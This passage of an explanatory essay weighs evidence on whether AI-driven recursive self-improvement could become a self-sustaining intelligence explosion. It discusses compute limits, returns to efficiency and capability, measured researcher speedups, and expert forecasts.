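They don't claim to know which version is right, and the data are poor. For every company and year, they assumed that research used a third as much compute as training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute on experiments that year as on final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong matters little if the true ratio stayed constant over time, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The estimate based on frontier experiments is especially vulnerable, because assuming a fixed ratio means assuming that the number of possible experiments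 never changed.

Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this helps little because the same algorithms also make the frontier model more powerful. If every experiment has to keep up with that model, the same chips can run no more experiments than before.

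A better answer is that good researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can predict how a full-sized model will behave from one that uses a thousandth of the compute, they can run a thousand small experiments with the compute for one large one. Whitfill and Wu add that a fixed ability to do this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it. But even well-chosen small experiments can miss a problem that a larger one would reveal. HybridNorm, for example, worked at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion.

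#### If algorithms themselves need more compute

Fixed chips could also limit how much a new algorithm is worth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, illustrate this with an extreme case. A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and C is the capability of the resulting model:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms make the model more capable while A is smaller than T. Once A reaches T, further discoveries have no effect until the laboratory gets more chips. For example, if T is fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles the model's capability, but a further increase to 200 has no effect.

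Real algorithms are less extreme, but Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help more at larger scales. Tadepalli lists their estimate of the remaining gains, which don't depend on scale, as about 9 percent a year. If these were the only gains available on fixed chips, r would be about 0.1.

Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reason not to treat that number as a forecast. Laboratories expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that work well in large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as many university groups already do, but nobody knows how many they would find.

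Laboratories could test the compute objection by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labor and compute. Because this is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor in the experiment, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### More AI researchers or more capable ones

An improvement can speed up later AI research by letting more copies of the current model run or by helping to train a more capable successor. When AlphaEvolve sped up attention for a model that answers requests, the same chips could run more copies of that model. If those copies do research, the speedup adds AI researchers. The tiling rule for training Gemini can help only through the successor, which may be able to do research tasks that the current model can't.

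Much of the earlier work counts only the extra copies of the AI. Forethought notes that such a model describes an "efficiency explosion", since the AI never gets smarter. The model may still be useful as a lower bound, because a laboratory could also use its research effort to make the AI smarter.

In Tadepalli's model, efficiency and capability have separate rates of return, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. Improving only capability also fails, because the laboratory then spreads the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

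His efficiency return is the r of 1.07. To estimate the capability return, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of the growth to software. Under his assumptions, each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work still left to people.

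This gives a capability return of 3.45. Doubling total research raises that ceiling about elevenfold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them, but he warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

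The finding that efficiency is the bottleneck rests on weak evidence about capability. Tadepalli takes the distribution of task lengths from 96 tasks in METR's tests, and those tasks may not resemble a laboratory's work. He also assumes that AI keeps taking over the same share of the remaining work with each doubling, even when the tasks left require months of judgment. His model leaves out experiments, so he cannot use it to answer the compute objection.

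The nanoGPT speedrun provides evidence against each improvement speeding up the next. METR's agents found cheap improvements early but made little progress after spending the first few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. Once those apples are gone, ten more robots of the same height are useless, and only a taller one helps.

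In the apple-picking model, the gain from cheaper inference runs out quickly, and further progress depends on more capable successors. Tadepalli objects that the model treats AI labor as abundant. That assumption seems reasonable for tuning one small training program, where a few thousand dollars' worth of work exhausts the agent's ideas. In a laboratory with thousands of open problems, extra copies of the agent might remain useful for much longer.

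### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback that exists today. They focus on a core loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. Their wider model includes an economic loop, in which capable models bring in money for chips and data, but they leave this loop out of the calculation because it works more slowly.

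They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labor, chips or other outside inputs. For the core loop, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

1. The return to research, which is about 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year.
2. The effect of better algorithms on capability, which is about 6.5. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points.
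3. The effect of capability on research effort, for which there are almost no direct data.

The third quantity therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must make research about 15 percent more productive. At that level, the 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would double research effort, which is just enough to produce the next doubling in the same time.

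To see how close this is, Cunningham and colleagues start from the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's researchers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, the researchers would have had to report a nearly twelvefold gain.

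In the series, the fourfold gain corresponds to a k of about 0.56. Feedback that strong would make long-run progress about 2.3 times as fast as growth in staff and chips alone would, but progress would still fade if staff and chips stopped growing.

Both the gain and the threshold are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it came from users of Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put k between about 0.14 and 0.28. The threshold could also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year across the whole process, not threefold. With their other values unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent per point, and a fourfold gain would exceed it.

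Faster growth in research inputs would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. If laboratories make more progress but use far more AI labor to do it, the return on each unit of effort is lower than the progress alone suggests.

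A second way to estimate the feedback uses spending. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one extra capability point has the same benefit as roughly 15 to 35 percent more AI labor. No laboratory publishes how much of its research budget goes to AI labor, but if the share were a tenth, the extra point would raise total research effort by only about 1.5 to 3 percent, a tenth to a fifth of what the threshold requires.

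In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain an explosion. If the threshold is k = 1, today's k would be 0.1 to 0.2, and feedback would make progress only 11 to 25 percent faster. That speedup is well below the result based on Anthropic's survey but close to the one based on METR's.

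#### Why the feedback could strengthen or stall

An average over the past two years may understate what the newest models contribute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which hardly helped. They expect the effect of each capability point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's note calls the calculation "very loose" and says the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming.

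Even if the feedback passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. If a kernel already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, AI research can at most double its speed on that chip. By Amdahl's law, further gains then have to come from other parts of training. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows unless AI also learns to improve the rest.

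The acceleration could also remain narrow, with AI improving rapidly at work that programs can check and much more slowly at everything else. The core loop only requires a successor to be better at AI research.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more confident that the process has begun, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". His claim is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate if he means that AI already speeds up its own development, but would contradict it if he means that the acceleration could continue without more people or chips.

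In a September 2026 paper, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others argue that an intelligence explosion deserves urgent attention. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Clark had earlier estimated a chance of about 60 percent that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 were more skeptical. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, gave 8 percent.

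These predictions concern more than one event. An AI that can carry out a months-long project has become more capable in Tadepalli's sense, because it can do work that previously needed people. But the project will still take months if the AI costs as much to run as the people it replaces, or waits as long for chips to run its experiments.
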